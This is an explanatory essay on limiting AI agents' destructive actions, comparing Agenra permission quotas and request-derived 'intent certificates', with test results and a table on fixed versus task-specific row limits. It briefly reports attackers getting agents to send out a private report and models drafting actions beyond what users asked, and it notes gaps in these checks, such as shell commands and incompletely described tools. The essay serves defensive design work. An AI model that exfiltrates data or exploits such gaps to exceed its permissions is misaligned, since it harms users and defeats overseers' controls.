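A shell program can't tell whether a person or a model is answering, so the harness has to put the question to the user.

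### Counting against the permission

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for writing an agent's permissions with limits built in. Each permission names an action, the objects it covers and a quota, which is one unit unless the developer sets another number. A checker outside the agent's control deducts units from the quota before each tool runs. If a tool takes a list, the checker deducts one unit for every item, even if the same item appears twice.

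Suppose Ana's agent has a tool that deletes the cards for a list of accounts, with a quota of 40 units for the entire task. A call with 3,000 accounts needs 3,000 units, so the checker rejects the whole call and no cards are deleted. Splitting the work into smaller calls doesn't get round the quota, because they all count towards the same 40 units. If the limit applied to each call separately, the agent could delete the cards for all 3,000 accounts in 75 calls of 40 accounts each.

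A quota for the whole task can still leave a job half done. If the agent sends two lists of 25 accounts, the first passes and the second fails because only 15 units of the quota are left.

Failed calls also count against the quota. If the service times out after receiving all 40 accounts, the quota is used up and the agent can't retry. Counting failed calls is the right choice for refunds but inconvenient for deletions.

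Each action also has to stay within the permissions set by both the user and the application. If an application allows at most 100 deletions, that limit still applies when the user authorizes 3,000.

The counting relies on an accurate description of each tool. In one of Shivakumar and colleagues' tests, a batch tool's description left out some of the tool's effects, and the checker allowed a deletion that wasn't listed. A coding agent's shell has this problem with almost every command. The argument of `rm *.txt` is one piece of text, so there is no list of files to count against a quota. To use such quotas, a developer would have to replace the shell with tools that take explicit lists, at least for deletions.

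Most of the evaluation concerns changes to permissions. Widening a permission can block a task that used to work. Suppose an agent may delete B once under its first permission and A once under its second, and a developer extends the first to also cover A. Agenra counts each deletion against the first permission that fits, so deleting A now uses up the only permission that covers B. The agent can no longer delete A and then B, but it can now delete A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 such revisions. The 21 that kept every required task working all passed their checks, and the other 30 did not.

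Another test used a real quota from an open-source app builder that raised its free allowance from five messages to ten. In scripted runs, batches of up to five messages passed under the old limit and batches of up to ten passed under the new one, while larger batches failed. This confirms that the counter works, but no model chose the actions.

The trials with live models tested other risks. In one, attackers tried to make an agent send out a private report. Without a guard, they succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts with the model Qwen and 1 of 20 with Hermes. Agenra reduced both to zero, and so did a simpler, hand-written guard.

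### Bounds taken from the request

The usefulness of an Agenra quota depends on the number someone chooses for it. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) instead derives limits from each request. Its system turns the user's message into a short-lived "intent certificate" that lists the permitted kinds of action, the resources they may touch and limits on their effects, such as a maximum number of items. The certificate can only narrow the agent's existing permissions.

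For example, an agent's account may allow it to read records and export them in bulk. A user asks to see the current period's records and a summary of anything unusual. The certificate permits reading records from that period but no exports, so the system hides the export tool and rejects any call to it. If the user asks to delete record 123, a call that targets record 124 fails, and no certificate permits deletion by wildcard.

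Zhu and Wang first tested 176 scripted cases with certificates they wrote themselves. Of these, 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. In all 74, the system with ordinary permissions alone either exposed a dangerous tool that the request didn't justify or accepted an unjustified action. With certificates, this never happened. The result shows that the system enforces correct certificates, but not whether a model can write them.

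In the next test, three open-weight models wrote the certificates and chose the actions:

| Type of trial | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or ambiguous request | 198 | 40 unjustified drafts accepted for review, none carried out |
| Ordinary request | 108 | 36 drafts for review, none completed directly |

In 67 of the ordinary trials, the agent's call was malformed, so the system was safe partly because it did so little. Of the 40 unjustified drafts, 24 were requests to create a record with a larger amount than the user asked for, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch the increase.

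A separate test of 55 requests suggests why. The models identified the type of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases and the permitted effects in 78% to 91%, but the exact resources and ranges in only 18% to 58%. Zhu and Wang give no separate figure for item counts. All three models are well behind today's best, which would probably make fewer such errors.

Stricter checks on the certificates would have stopped all 40 drafts, according to a recalculation from the recorded runs. But only 14% of ordinary requests would then have led to a usable draft, down from 33%.

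### Whether a limit blocks wanted work

Developers have a good reason to dislike numeric limits. A planned migration may change millions of rows, and an agent that can't carry it out is of little use. No single number suits every task, as a fixed limit of 5,000 rows shows:

| Request | Intended rows | Rows reached by a mistake | Fixed limit of 5,000 | Limit set for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
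| Cancel the test orders | 312 | 1.9 million | Stops only the mistake | 400: stops only the mistake |
| Delete one customer's finished tasks | 30 | 1,200 | Allows both | 50: stops only the mistake |
| Delete all finished tasks | 4 million | 9 million | Stops both | 4.5 million: stops only the mistake |

Any fixed limit high enough for the 4 million tasks would also let through the mistaken deletion of 1,200. The objection therefore rules out a single limit for everything, but not a limit based on the particular job. The developer who plans a migration can usually estimate its size and write the estimate next to the code.

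A rough figure is usually enough, as with the expected row count. The figure for the last row has to be more accurate, because the mistake is only about twice the size of the intended deletion.

Many requests don't imply a number. A user who asks an agent to clear out old log files may not know how many there are, but the request does imply a place, so the harness can limit the deletion to the log folder. The harness can also set a fixed limit and ask the user, instead of refusing, when a command exceeds it. If the limit stops a legitimate command, the user only has to answer one question, such as whether to delete 48,000 files from `logs/`. People rarely run migrations often enough for this to become tiresome.

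The agent shouldn't choose the limit alone after counting the matches, for the same reason it shouldn't choose the expected number of rows that way. Zhu and Wang's results suggest that models, at least weaker ones, are also unreliable at extracting limits from the request. The safest sources for the limit are a number the user gives and a list the user has approved.

No published trial appears to have given coding agents a numeric limit on files or rows and measured how many harmful commands the limit stopped or how much wanted work it blocked. The case for such limits rests on arithmetic and on past accidents that a limit would have prevented.
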